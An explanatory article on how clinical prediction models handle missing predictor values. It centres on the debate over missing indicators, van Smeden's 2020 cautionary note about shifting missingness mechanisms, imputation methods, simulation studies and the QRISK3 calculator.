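# Maarten van Smeden on missing data and the missing indicator method in prediction research

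## What is a missing indicator, and what else can a prediction model do about missing data?

Maarten van Smeden is a medical statistician and associate professor of epidemiologic methods at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, where he heads the methodology research programme at the Julius Center for Health Sciences and Primary Care (UMC Utrecht profile page, *Maarten van Smeden*). He studies how researchers develop, validate and implement prediction models, and much of his writing on the subject is critical. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, argues that no single test on new patients can establish that a model works, because patients and measurement practices differ between clinics and change over time. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), an appraisal tool with van Smeden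 as last author, cites two decades of reviews in which most published models, including AI-based ones, were of poor quality.

Van Smeden, Heinze and colleagues (2022), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence-based prediction models for cardiovascular disease*, warn that testing a model only on patients with complete records can raise unrealistic expectations of how it will perform in daily practice. A popular way to handle missing data is the missing indicator, which uses the absence of a measurement as a predictor. Van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons (2020) published a short warning about it, *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*.

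### A model and a gap in the record

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns information about a patient (the predictors) into an estimated probability of some event (the outcome). A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a condition now, a prognostic model the chance of developing it later. The traditional form is logistic regression. With a single predictor X, say total cholesterol in mmol/L, and an outcome Y that equals 1 if the patient develops cardiovascular disease within ten years, the model is

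$$P(Y=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bX)}}$$

or, in the shorter notation that statisticians prefer, logit P(Y=1) = a + bX. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Researchers estimate a and b from development data, which are the records of patients whose outcome is already known. Take invented values of a = −5 and b = 0.5. A patient with a cholesterol of 5.4 then has log odds of −2.3 and a predicted risk of about 9%, while a patient at 7.4 has a predicted risk of about 21%.

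Real models have many more predictors, and the records rarely contain all of them. Data can be missing during development, during validation (testing the model on other patients) and at deployment, when a doctor wants a prediction for a patient. Some models require complete information at deployment, but others don't. For example, QRISK3, a British calculator of cardiovascular risk, will produce an estimate without a cholesterol result, as Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) note in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*.

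### Why the value is missing

Suppose the development data are 10,000 general practice records, and 4,000 of them have no cholesterol value. The harm this does depends on the process that caused the values to be missing, called the missingness mechanism. Statisticians distinguish three such mechanisms, and *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) defines them concisely.

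If a computer fault wiped 4,000 results at random, the values are missing completely at random (MCAR), meaning the gaps are unrelated to anything about the patients, whether recorded or not.

If general practitioners order the cholesterol test mainly for older patients and those with high blood pressure, and the record contains age and blood pressure, the values are missing at random (MAR). The name is unfortunate, since missingness is random only among patients with similar recorded data, not across the whole practice. A 58-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 and no cholesterol result has, on average, the same cholesterol as a tested 58-year-old with the same blood pressure.

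If doctors skip the cholesterol test because of something they noticed but didn't record, such as a patient's diet or evident fitness, the values are missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that missingness depends on unobserved data, possibly on the cholesterol level itself. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives a similar example, in which the doctor saw no need for a cholesterol test. The missingness is informative because the empty field is itself a sign of lower risk.

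Analysts cannot tell from the dataset alone whether MAR or MNAR holds, because checking would require the missing values. They have to argue for one or the other from what they know about the clinic. Sisk and colleagues consider the MAR assumption often dubious for routinely collected health data.

Missingness can be related to the outcome, even one that lies years ahead, because an unrecorded trait such as frailty both prompts the doctor to order a test and makes the disease more likely. This is MAR in the development data, where the outcome is recorded, but MNAR for a new patient, whose outcome nobody has observed yet. For simplicity, Sisk and colleagues call it MNAR-Y at every stage, and use MNAR-X for missingness that depends on the value of the incomplete predictor.

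### What to do with one incomplete record

A hypothetical patient in the development data is a 58-year-old woman with a systolic blood pressure of 150 and no recorded cholesterol. She did not develop cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) describe the usual ways of handling a record like hers.

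*Complete case analysis* drops every patient with a missing value, so the analyst fits the model to the 6,000 patients who have complete data. This is simple, but it can discard many records when many predictors have gaps. With ten predictors, each missing independently in 5% of patients, it discards about 40% of the records. The fitted model also can't make a prediction for a new patient without a cholesterol result, unless someone measures it or handles the missing value another way.

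*Mean imputation* keeps her and fills the field with the average of the measured values, say 5.4. Every other unmeasured patient also gets 5.4 or, in a slightly refined version, the average for their sex and age group. At deployment the clinic needs only the stored average. The drawback is that real differences between the unmeasured patients disappear.

*Regression imputation* estimates her cholesterol from the rest of her record. Using the 6,000 patients with a result, the analyst fits a second model that predicts cholesterol from age and blood pressure. If the equation were 3.0 + 0.02 × age + 0.01 × blood pressure, her value would be 3.0 + 1.16 + 1.50, or about 5.7. Anyone else missing a result would get the same value if they had the same age and blood pressure. The filled-in values therefore lie exactly on the regression line, without the scatter of real measurements, which makes the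 predictors look more strongly correlated than they are. But a clinic can easily use the method on new patients, one at a time, by storing the equation with the prediction model.

*Multiple imputation* restores the scatter by drawing a value at random from the distribution of cholesterol levels plausible for her. The value might be 4.9 in one copy of the dataset, 6.3 in the next and 5.5 in another. Twenty draws produce twenty completed datasets. The analyst fits the prediction model in each and averages the coefficients using Rubin's rules, which also turn the differences between the copies into a measure of uncertainty. Like regression imputation, the method in its standard form assumes MAR.

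The *missing indicator* involves no guess about her cholesterol. The analyst adds a variable R to the model, equal to 1 when the value is missing and 0 when it is observed:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1)=a+bX+cR$$

The formula needs a number for X, so the analyst enters a fixed value k wherever R = 1. A patient with measured cholesterol has log odds of a + bX, while patients with missing cholesterol all have the same log odds, a + bk + c. So c is the difference in log odds between a patient whose cholesterol is missing and one whose measured cholesterol is k.

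The choice of k changes c without changing any prediction, so c is easy to misread. Suppose again that a = −5 and b = 0.5, and that 4% of the unmeasured patients developed the disease, which corresponds to log odds of −3.18. With k = 0, c is +1.82, which looks as if a missing test raises the risk, but this c compares an unmeasured patient with one whose cholesterol is zero, and no such patient exists. With k at the average of 5.4, c is −0.88, which means an unmeasured patient has about 0.42 times the odds of someone measured at the average. In both versions the predicted risk for an unmeasured patient is 4%. The coefficient c only reflects why the doctors in the development data ordered the test for some patients and not for others, so a negative c doesn't mean that skipping the test protects patients.

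When a model has other predictors, such as age, the missing indicator method gives each of them the same coefficient whether or not a patient has a cholesterol value. This is a compromise, because age also has to make up for the missing cholesterol value in patients without one. The *pattern sub-model* approach avoids this by fitting a separate prediction model for each combination of available predictors. Our patient would get a prediction from a model that contains only age and blood pressure, fitted to patients who also lack a cholesterol value. But this approach can require many models. Ten predictors have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations, and many of these will have very few patients.

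Analysts can also combine the indicator with imputation, as Sisk and colleagues do, by filling in X with regression or multiple imputation and adding R to the model. Then c reflects the difference between a patient whose imputed cholesterol is 5.7 and one whose measured cholesterol is 5.7, so it captures any information in the missingness beyond the imputed value. Some machine learning methods get a similar result in a different way. For example, Groenwold points out that decision trees can treat "missing" as its own category.

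### The outcome as a clue to the missing value

The imputation equation above used age and blood pressure, but it could also use the outcome, meaning whether the patient went on to develop the disease, which the development data record. If high cholesterol goes with cardiovascular disease, a patient who had a heart attack probably had higher cholesterol than a similar patient who did not. According to *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (2023), an analyst who wants unbiased coefficients must include the outcome when imputing with random draws, and should leave it out when imputing a single predicted value.

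The reason is easiest to see in ordinary linear regression with a continuous outcome. The coefficient b for cholesterol is then the covariance between the outcome and the part of cholesterol that age and blood pressure do not explain, divided by the variance of that part. Suppose 40% of the cholesterol values are missing completely at random.

- Random draws without the outcome: the filled-in values have the right variance but no covariance with the outcome beyond what age and blood pressure explain. Only the 60% of measured records add to the top of the ratio, while all records add to the bottom. The estimate shrinks to 0.6b.
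- One predicted value without the outcome: the unexplained part is zero in every filled-in record, so these records add nothing to the top or the bottom, and the estimate stays at b.
- One predicted value with the outcome: the filled-in records now have the full covariance but too little variance. If the unexplained part of cholesterol has a squared correlation of 0.1 with the outcome, the estimate rises to b/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 1.6b.
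- Random draws with the outcome: covariance and variance are both right, and the estimate is b.

In a logistic model the numbers differ, but the errors are in the same directions. The developers of QRISK, the predecessor of QRISK3, initially made this mistake by running their random-draw imputation without the outcome.

An imputation model that uses the outcome can't be applied to a new patient, because nobody yet knows whether she will, for example, develop cardiovascular disease in the next ten years. Developers who want to allow missing values at deployment can use the outcome during development and drop it later, which leaves two different imputation models in one pipeline. Or they can leave it out from the start and accept some bias in the coefficients. It isn't obvious which is better, because a prediction model is meant to predict accurately, and unbiased coefficients don't guarantee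 that.

Multiple imputation is also less practical for new patients because standard software generally does not output a reusable imputation model. Methodologists have therefore proposed adding the new patient's record to the original development data and running the imputation again. This requires access to thousands of other people's records for each prediction, while regression imputation requires only a few stored equations.

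### Measuring how well the predictions do

Comparisons of these methods use several performance measures, including calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed risks. Researchers usually report two summaries of calibration. *Calibration-in-the-large* compares the average predicted risk with the proportion of patients who have the event. If a model predicts a mean risk of 12% and 8% of patients have the event, it overestimates risk on average. Statisticians often express this as an intercept, which is ideally 0 and is positive when the predicted risks are too low on average. The *calibration slope* describes the spread of the predicted risks. It is ideally 1, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

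The *C-statistic* measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ovarian cancer model. Dividing all its predicted probabilities by 100 would leave the C-statistic unchanged, but women at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery based on those predictions.

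The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better. Its scale depends on how common the outcome is. If 10% of patients have the event, a useless model that assigns everyone a 10% risk scores 0.09.

All four measures can differ for the same model depending on whether the test patients have missing values. Martin and colleagues call a model's performance in deployment *ideal performance* when every predictor is measured, and *pragmatic performance* when some values are missing and the clinic has to fill them in.

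## Why did van Smeden and his colleagues warn against missing indicators in 2020?

Statisticians objected to the missing indicator long before 2020, mostly because it distorts coefficients, and in research on causes the coefficient is the result. Suppose researchers use patient records to study whether a painkiller raises the risk of heart disease. Doctors decided who got the drug, and patients with high blood pressure take it more often and also have more heart disease, so the researchers adjust for blood pressure. But some patients have no blood pressure reading. If the researchers use a missing indicator to keep these patients in the analysis, the estimated effect is roughly a weighted average of an adjusted effect, from the patients with a reading, and an unadjusted effect, from the patients without one. If the drug is harmless but appears to add 5 percentage points of risk before adjustment,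 and 40% of patients have no reading, the estimate is about 2 points.

This happens even when the readings are missing completely at random, and Sisk and colleagues note that causal inference researchers advise against the indicator in that case too. Randomised trials are an exception. When the drug is assigned at random, blood pressure is on average the same in both groups, so the adjusted effect, the unadjusted effect and any average of the two are all unbiased. This makes the indicator an acceptable way to keep every participant in the analysis.

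Later work narrowed the objection. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, blame the fixed value that analysts enter for X, not the indicator. If analysts fill the gaps by regression imputation and then add the indicator, the coefficients are unbiased whenever those from a complete case analysis would be. Sperrin and Martin (2020), in *Multiple imputation with missing indicators as proxies for unmeasured variables*, even recommend indicators for causal studies, but only as a supplement to multiple imputation. If an indicator's coefficient is clearly not zero, researchers then know that the data may be MNAR or that they may have overlooked a confounder.

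### Why prediction might be different

In 2020 Matthew Sperrin, Glen Martin, Rose Sisk and Niels Peek argued for separate rules in *Missing data should be handled differently for prediction than for description or causal explanation*. As Sisk and colleagues relay it, the usual argument for multiple imputation relies too heavily on principles from causal and descriptive research, which matter less when the goal is an accurate prediction.

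In the cholesterol example, the coefficient for age partly makes up for the missing value in patients without a test result. A researcher who wants to know what ageing itself does to the heart would call this bias, but a doctor who knows only the patient's age can predict risk better with this coefficient, because it includes the effect of the higher cholesterol that usually comes with age.

When missingness is informative, a model without an indicator also throws that information away.

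### The assumption that comes with the indicator

Van Smeden and colleagues' three-page cautionary note appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in September 2020, in the same issue as the article by Sperrin's group. Utrecht University's repository classes it as a comment, presumably on that article. Despite the disagreement, van Smeden later wrote the simulation study on missing indicators with all four members of Sperrin's group.

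In that study, Sisk and colleagues summarise the note's argument. Using a missing indicator in a model requires the additional assumption that the missingness mechanism stays the same from development through to deployment. They call this assumption generally dubious, especially for routinely collected health data. How readily doctors measure a predictor is likely to vary between care providers and settings, and it changes over time with guidelines and clinical practice. Such a change can alter the relationship between the indicator and the outcome, and the model may perform worse as a result.

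Ordinary predictors can have this problem too, for instance when laboratories switch to a different assay. But a patient's cholesterol value depends mainly on the patient, while whether it is recorded at all depends largely on a doctor's decisions, which a new guideline can change within months.

### An invented example

Suppose doctors test half of their patients for a marker, tending to choose those at higher risk, and that 20% of the tested patients later develop a disease, compared with 5% of the untested. A model whose only predictor is whether a patient was tested would predict a 20% risk for tested patients and 5% for untested ones. A real model would also use the test result, but leaving it out keeps the arithmetic simple.

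Now the testing policy changes while the patients stay the same, so the overall risk remains 12.5%. In one version, the clinic is short of test kits and tests a random half of its patients. In another, doctors follow a new guideline to test everyone.

| Who gets the test | Actual risk, tested | Actual risk, untested | Average prediction | C-statistic | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The half that doctors worry about | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 0.67 | 0.104 |
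| A random half | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.50 | 0.115 |
| Everyone | 12.5% | no such patients | 20% | 0.50 | 0.115 |

Random testing is the harder change to detect, because calibration-in-the-large still looks perfect. The average prediction and the average risk are both 12.5%, but every patient's prediction is 7.5 percentage points too high or too low. If the clinic offered treatment to patients with a predicted risk above 10%, who received it would depend only on chance. To detect the problem, an analyst would have to check the calibration slope, which falls from 1 to 0, or the C-statistic.

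When everyone is tested, the error is easier to spot. The model predicts 20% for everybody, so the clinic would offer treatment to the whole population. Groenwold simulated both changes with a somewhat more realistic model.

A model that ignores testing and predicts 12.5% for everyone has a Brier score of 0.109 under all three policies. Compared with this model, the indicator improves the score by about 0.006 as long as the doctors' habits don't change, and worsens it by the same amount under either new policy.

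A moderate change in doctors' testing habits can be enough for the indicator to make predictions worse. If doctors still test half the patients but choose them less carefully, the 15-point gap in risk between tested and untested patients shrinks. The indicator model has a better Brier score than predicting 12.5% for everyone only while the gap is larger than 7.5 points. It still does better when the actual risks are 18% and 7%, but does worse when they are 15% and 10%, even though tested patients are still at higher risk.

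### The case for using the missingness pattern

The best argument on the other side is that methods which use the missingness pattern can give optimal predictions even when data are MNAR, where standard multiple imputation has no such guarantee. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume showed this for pattern sub-models. Their proof is short. Let L be the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared error, and let m stand for a pattern of missing values. The expected loss over all patients is

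$$E[L]=\sum_m P(m)\,E[L\mid m]$$

which is the average loss within each pattern, weighted by how common the pattern is. Each sub-model affects only its own term. If every sub-model has the lowest possible loss for its own patients, the total must also be as low as possible. Nobody has to work out why the values are missing, because a patient without a cholesterol result gets a prediction based on other patients without one.

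The proof compares only models of the same type, such as linear models with linear models, and it doesn't cover the C-statistic, which compares patients across patterns. It also applies to the best possible sub-models, and a rare pattern may have too few patients to fit a sub-model close to the best. For rare patterns, Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume instead fit the model to everyone who has the necessary predictors, including patients with more complete records.

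Missing indicators can achieve the same thing. Let X be cholesterol and Z age, and suppose the analyst fills in missing cholesterol with the regression equation X = α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>Z. The prediction model contains the indicator R and its interactions with both predictors:

$$\beta_0+\beta_1X+\beta_2Z+R\,(\delta_0+\delta_1X+\delta_2Z)$$

For a patient with no cholesterol value, R is 1 and the imputed value takes the place of X, which gives

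$$\big[\beta_0+\delta_0+(\beta_1+\delta_1)\alpha_0\big]+\big[\beta_2+\delta_2+(\beta_1+\delta_1)\alpha_1\big]Z$$

This is an intercept plus a coefficient for age. The δ terms let both take the values that best fit the untested patients, so the predictions match those of a sub-model with age alone. Without the interactions, the coefficient for age must equal β<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>α<sub>1</sub>, which may not fit the untested patients well. An indicator alone therefore only approximates the optimal method.

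Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume tested how much this optimality helps in practice, using data on 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients from SUPPORT, an American study of prognosis. They predicted a physiology score that runs from 0 to 100 from ten predictors. Of the patients, 3,842 had complete data, and the rest fell into 22 patterns of missing values. Pattern sub-models, multiple imputation and multiple imputation with indicators all performed about equally well. The researchers then made the missingness very informative by adding 25 points to the score of every patient without a blood oxygen measurement. In the altered data, pattern sub-models and imputation with indicators had about half the prediction error of ordinary multiple imputation.

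### Two different things to predict

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, March 2026) explains how a method can be biased for causal research but optimal for prediction. It distinguishes two probabilities that a model might be built to estimate. The *missingness-unconditional* probability is the patient's risk given the recorded values. The *missingness-conditional* probability is the risk given those values and the fact that the others are missing.

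Their example is a model that predicts severe brain injury from the use of anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to tell the doctor which medicines they take, so an injury is more likely when the answer is missing. The conditional probability takes this into account, while the unconditional probability for a patient with no answer is the average risk. In the invented testing example, the conditional probabilities are 20% and 5%, and the unconditional probability is 12.5% for everyone.

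Catoire and colleagues then ask what is needed to estimate each probability. The conditional probability needs no assumption about the missingness mechanism, because the development data contain patients with every common missingness pattern, along with their outcomes. The unconditional probability is harder to estimate. Estimating the risk at a cholesterol of 7.4 regardless of testing, for example, requires knowing how untested patients with a cholesterol of 7.4 fared, and nobody knows which patients those are. Multiple imputation makes estimation possible by assuming MAR, or the slightly weaker condition that missingness is unrelated to the missing value among patients with the same recorded data and the same outcome.

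Their simulations, which used one incomplete predictor and five missingness mechanisms, three of them MNAR, support this. The methods that use the missingness pattern came very close to the best achievable error under all five mechanisms. Multiple imputation without indicators came close to the unconditional optimum under only one of the three MNAR mechanisms, the one that satisfies the weaker assumption.

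Their real data are less convincing. They predicted severe injury in 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, 147 of whom had it. Pattern sub-models had a Brier score of 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228 and multiple imputation with indicators 0.299. But predicting the average risk of 21.7% for everyone would score 0.170. The sub-models did barely better than that, and both imputation models did far worse. Catoire and colleagues suspect that their indicator model did poorly because it lacked interaction terms, but this can't explain the poor score of the model without indicators.

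The Bordeaux data also show how hard it is to guess why a value is missing. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip pulse oximetry, a quick measurement of blood oxygen, in patients who don't look badly hurt. Yet the hypoxaemia variable, which depends on it, was missing in 33% of patients with severe injuries and only 14% of the others.

### What the reply leaves standing

Health data are often MNAR, but the mathematical results show that this alone is no reason to avoid indicators in prediction. However, "optimal under any mechanism" holds only if the mechanism stays the same. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume deliberately gave their simulated new patients the same mechanism as the development data, and Catoire and colleagues did not study what happens when it changes. Van Smeden and his colleagues questioned this assumption in their 2020 note, so the proofs don't refute their warning.

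Catoire and colleagues agree and cite the note. They call a change in the mechanism a "missingness shift" and warn that it may cause enough distortion to cancel the benefit of using the pattern, but does not affect a good estimate of the unconditional probability. Researchers can cause such a shift by taking extra care to collect complete data for development, which makes the missingness mechanism differ from the one in ordinary clinics.

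So the developer has to choose which assumption to rely on. A model with indicators requires future doctors to take measurements much as past doctors did, while a model without them requires MAR, or something close to it, in the development data. The first assumption has the practical advantage that a hospital can check it later by comparing testing rates, and the outcomes of tested and untested patients, with those in the development data. Later monitoring can't check MAR because it doesn't reveal the values that were missing during development.

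*Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of prediction methods, is less cautious, stating that changing measurement protocols should not be a concern if a model stays in the setting where it was developed. That seems too optimistic if "setting" only means the same hospital, because guidelines change there too.

The warning also applies to models without an explicit indicator. *Missing Data Imputation for Prediction* shows that replacing missing values with a fixed value works for prediction if that value is distinctive enough to reveal which data were missing, so it effectively acts as an indicator. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) proposes decision trees that rely as little as possible on predictors likely to be missing, but acknowledges that these too may perform worse if the missingness changes.

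Even complete case analysis depends on who got tested. Catoire and colleagues point out that a model fitted only to complete records estimates the risk of patients whose doctors measured everything. In the invented example, this model would predict 20% for everyone, which is right for the patients doctors used to test but far too high once they test the whole population.

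## Do missing indicators improve predictions in simulations?

Rose Sisk at the University of Manchester led the most direct attempt to measure how much an indicator improves predictions, a study that van Smeden wrote with Sperrin's group. It appeared as a preprint in June 2022 and in *Statistical Methods in Medical Research* in 2023. The indicator made very little difference in most of the simulated settings. The exception was MNAR-Y, where it improved predictions if clinics could leave values missing at deployment and worsened them if clinics had to measure everything.

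### The design

Each simulated patient had two predictors, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, with a correlation of 0.4, and 10% of patients had the outcome. X<sub>2</sub> was always available. X<sub>1</sub> was missing in 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of patients, and another logistic model determined which ones:

$$\text{logit}\,P(R=1)=\beta_0+\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2+\beta_YY$$

When all three slopes are 0, the values are MCAR. A positive β<sub>2</sub> alone makes them MAR, a positive β<sub>1</sub> makes them MNAR-X and a positive β<sub>Y</sub> makes them MNAR-Y. The slopes were 0, 0.5 or 1, so patients with high predictor values or with the outcome were the most likely to lack a value. This is closer to the example of brain injury patients who can't say which medicines they take than to the cholesterol example, where the pattern is reversed because doctors test the people they worry about.

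The researchers also varied how strongly the predictors affected the outcome, which brought the total to 864 configurations. For each one, they generated 10,000 records, developed the models on half and tested them on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. They discuss in detail the results from configurations with strong predictors and half of the X<sub>1</sub> values missing, where the choice of method should matter more than usual.

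In the development half, they filled in missing values by multiple imputation (20 copies) or regression imputation, each with and without the outcome in the imputation model. They then fitted three prediction models: one with only the predictors and their interaction, one that added the indicator R, and one that also added an interaction between R and X<sub>1</sub>. They tested the models in simulated clinics that either measured X<sub>1</sub> in every patient or left it missing as often as in the development data and imputed it without the outcome, as a real clinic would have to.

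### Clinics that measure everything

When data were complete at deployment, multiple imputation did best with the outcome in the imputation model and regression imputation did best without it, which agrees with the usual advice. Used this way, the two methods performed about equally well. Regression imputation with the outcome failed under every missingness mechanism because it made the coefficients much too large, as in the linear example, where the estimate rose to 1.6b.

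In this clinic every new patient has R = 0, so the indicator's term drops out of every prediction. Yet including it during development still improved the average predicted risk under MAR and MNAR-X. Under MNAR-X, for example, the missing values are higher than the imputation model predicts, because the analyst fitted that model to patients whose values tended to be lower. The unmeasured patients therefore have more events than their imputed values can explain. This excess distorts the intercept and the other coefficients unless the model includes an indicator, whose coefficient absorbs most of it. The rest of the model then describes the measured patients. It also applies to everyone else, since under MNAR-X two patients with the same X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> have the same risk whether or not anyone recorded X<sub>1</sub>.

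### Clinics that allow missing values

When values could be missing at deployment, it was better to leave the outcome out of the imputation model during development too, even with multiple imputation. Including the outcome made calibration clearly worse and Brier scores only slightly worse. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume had found the same problem in their own simulations.

This goes against the standard advice, and it means the models with biased coefficients predicted better. In the linear example, random draws made without the outcome shrank the coefficient from b to 0.6b. At deployment, 40% of the values are again random draws, which add no information about a patient to the other predictors. A model with the coefficient b would give those draws as much weight as real measurements, so its predictions would be too extreme. The shrunken coefficient is right for this mixture of measurements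 and draws.

Regression imputation without the outcome performed about as well as multiple imputation. Sisk and colleagues recommend it as the practical alternative because a clinic needs only the stored equations. Their comparison may slightly understate how well multiple imputation would do. They calculated performance in each of the 20 imputed copies and averaged the results, so every prediction used a single random draw. A clinic would more likely average a patient's 20 predictions, and the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. They chose their approach because averaging the predictions first can overestimate performance, but they concede that their approach is less realistic.

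Multiple imputation was also less affected by mistakes. When the analyst made the wrong choice about the outcome, regression imputation tended to do worse than the worst version of multiple imputation. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide from 2024, cites the study to support its statement that single imputation can perform well but multiple imputation is more stable.

Adding the indicator did not worsen predictions in this clinic under MCAR or MAR, and it slightly improved the models that used multiple imputation under MNAR-X. The gain was clearer under MNAR-Y, where models with the indicator had a lower Brier score and a higher C-statistic. They also outperformed a model developed and tested on complete data. This can happen because missingness under MNAR-Y depends on the outcome, so it contains information that the predictors don't.

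### Why the indicator can both help and harm under MNAR-Y

The strongest version of MNAR-Y in the simulation has β<sub>Y</sub> = 1. If half of the values are missing and missingness depends on nothing else, the patients divide as follows.

| | Share of patients with the outcome | Share of patients without it | Risk in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| X<sub>1</sub> missing | 71% | 48% | 14.2% |
| X<sub>1</sub> measured | 29% | 52% | 5.8% |

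In a clinic where X<sub>1</sub> goes missing in the same way, a new patient without a value has a higher risk, and the indicator accounts for it. But the gain is small, since a model with only the indicator would have a Brier score of 0.088, compared with 0.090 for predicting 10% for everyone.

Now suppose the clinic measures X<sub>1</sub> in everyone. Every patient has R = 0, so the model treats them all like the measured patients in the development data. But those patients had a low risk only because people who went on to have the outcome were more likely to be missing X<sub>1</sub>. With everyone measured, these people are in the R = 0 group too, and the predicted log odds are about 0.6 too low for every patient. Someone with a real risk of 10% gets a prediction of 5.8%, and the prediction reaches 10% only when the real risk is about 17%. If doctors offer treatment at a predicted risk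 of 10% or more, patients with a real risk between 10% and about 17% won't be offered it.

Sisk and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated clinics, where the average predicted risk was too low but the Brier score rose only slightly. Many treatment decisions can therefore be wrong even when the Brier score changes little. If missing values were instead more common in patients without the outcome, as when doctors test the people they worry about, the predictions would be too high.

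Regression imputation with an indicator did especially badly here. The calibration slope fell well below 1 when the clinic measured everything. Even when values could be missing, many predictions were very close to 0, and with the extra interaction some were close to 1. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, where the model fits chance features of the development data. The cause remains unclear, because overfitting is hard to accept as the whole explanation when the largest model had six coefficients and the development half contained about 500 patients with the outcome.

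### Recommendations, and what the study did not test

For clinics that measure everything, Sisk and colleagues recommend including the outcome in multiple imputation, and omitting the indicator if missingness depends on the outcome. For clinics that allow missing values, they recommend leaving the outcome out of the imputation at every stage, and consider an indicator worthwhile if the data are probably MNAR of either kind.

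The advice for the first kind of clinic is hard to follow, because the indicator improves predictions under MNAR-X and harms them under MNAR-Y, and both mechanisms make missing values more common among patients with the outcome. Under MNAR-X, this happens because patients with a high X<sub>1</sub> are more likely both to lack a value and to have the outcome. An analyst can easily check for the association, but needs to know why staff didn't take the measurement to tell the two mechanisms apart.

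The journal version's abstract is more favourable to indicators than the preprint's. According to the preprint, indicators improved performance "in some specific cases"; according to the journal version, they did so "in many cases". Both warn of harm when missingness depends on the outcome. The preprint's abstract also stated that regression imputation and indicators could marginally outperform multiple imputation, while the journal abstract describes the two imputation methods as comparable. The journal version adds an application to critical care data. Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025) view this line of research less favourably, writing in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* that recent work on data without repeated measurements suggested minimal benefit from indicators.

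The study's most important limitation here is that Sisk and colleagues kept the missingness mechanism constant from development to deployment, so they did not test the warning that van Smeden had published in 2020. They left the case of a changing mechanism, which Groenwold had already simulated, to further research.

The clinic that measures everything is a partial exception, because going from measuring half the patients to measuring all of them is a change in measurement practice, though the researchers didn't present it that way. The results suggest that such a change is dangerous when missingness depends on the outcome and fairly harmless when it depends only on the predictors.

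The study had only one incomplete predictor, so it also couldn't test models with dozens of indicators. Sisk and colleagues expect overfitting to be a greater concern in such models.

### QRISK3 and the blank cholesterol field

Whether a clinic allows missing values affects how researchers should develop and validate a model. For example, QRISK3's developers and users handle missing values differently.

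Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (2017), used the records of 7.9 million patients in English general practices. Only 39.8% of the women and 37.9% of the men had a recorded cholesterol ratio (total cholesterol divided by HDL cholesterol). The researchers filled in missing values by multiple imputation, with the outcome in the imputation model. They validated the model on 2.7 million patients, again using multiple imputation, and reported C-statistics of 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men.

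The online QRISK calculator lets users leave the cholesterol ratio, blood pressure and body mass index blank. It can't use the developers' imputation method because that method needs the outcome. According to *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain*, QRISK3 replaces a missing body mass index with the mean for people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. The published C-statistics therefore don't show how well the calculator works for someone who leaves fields blank.

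QRISK3 has no missing indicator for cholesterol, and adding one would be risky because of how its developers assembled the data. They accepted cholesterol results recorded after follow-up began, as long as the patient had not yet been diagnosed with cardiovascular disease. Patients who fell ill in the first year had little time to get tested, so a missing value would partly indicate early disease. This is a form of MNAR-Y caused by the study design, and a missing value in a new patient's record doesn't indicate the same thing.

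### Matching validation to deployment

Sisk and colleagues recommend that researchers handle missing data in validation exactly as the clinic will at deployment. In 2020, Hoogland, Barreveld and colleagues had argued in *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model* that validation should use methods that also work for a single new patient. Practice was often different. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues reviewed the models recommended for use in British healthcare and found inconsistent handling of missing data (*Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models*, 2021). A more recent validation of QRISK3, in *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* (2025), does follow the recommendation from Sisk and colleagues. It copied QRISK3's own approach to missing data, for example by counting people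 with no smoking record as non-smokers.

Tsvetanova and colleagues followed up on the Sisk study by testing which combinations of methods are compatible, in a paper first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. Three of Sisk's co-authors took part, but van Smeden did not. The paper defines methods as compatible if the one used in development reduces the model's performance at deployment as little as possible, and the one used in validation gives an unbiased estimate of that performance.

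They simulated 600 scenarios, with 100,000 patients each for development and validation. One of the two predictors was again incomplete, but the missingness mechanism could now differ between the two datasets. They compared complete case analysis, mean imputation, regression imputation, multiple imputation with and without the outcome, and pattern sub-models. They did not test missing indicators, so the results are only indirect evidence about them.

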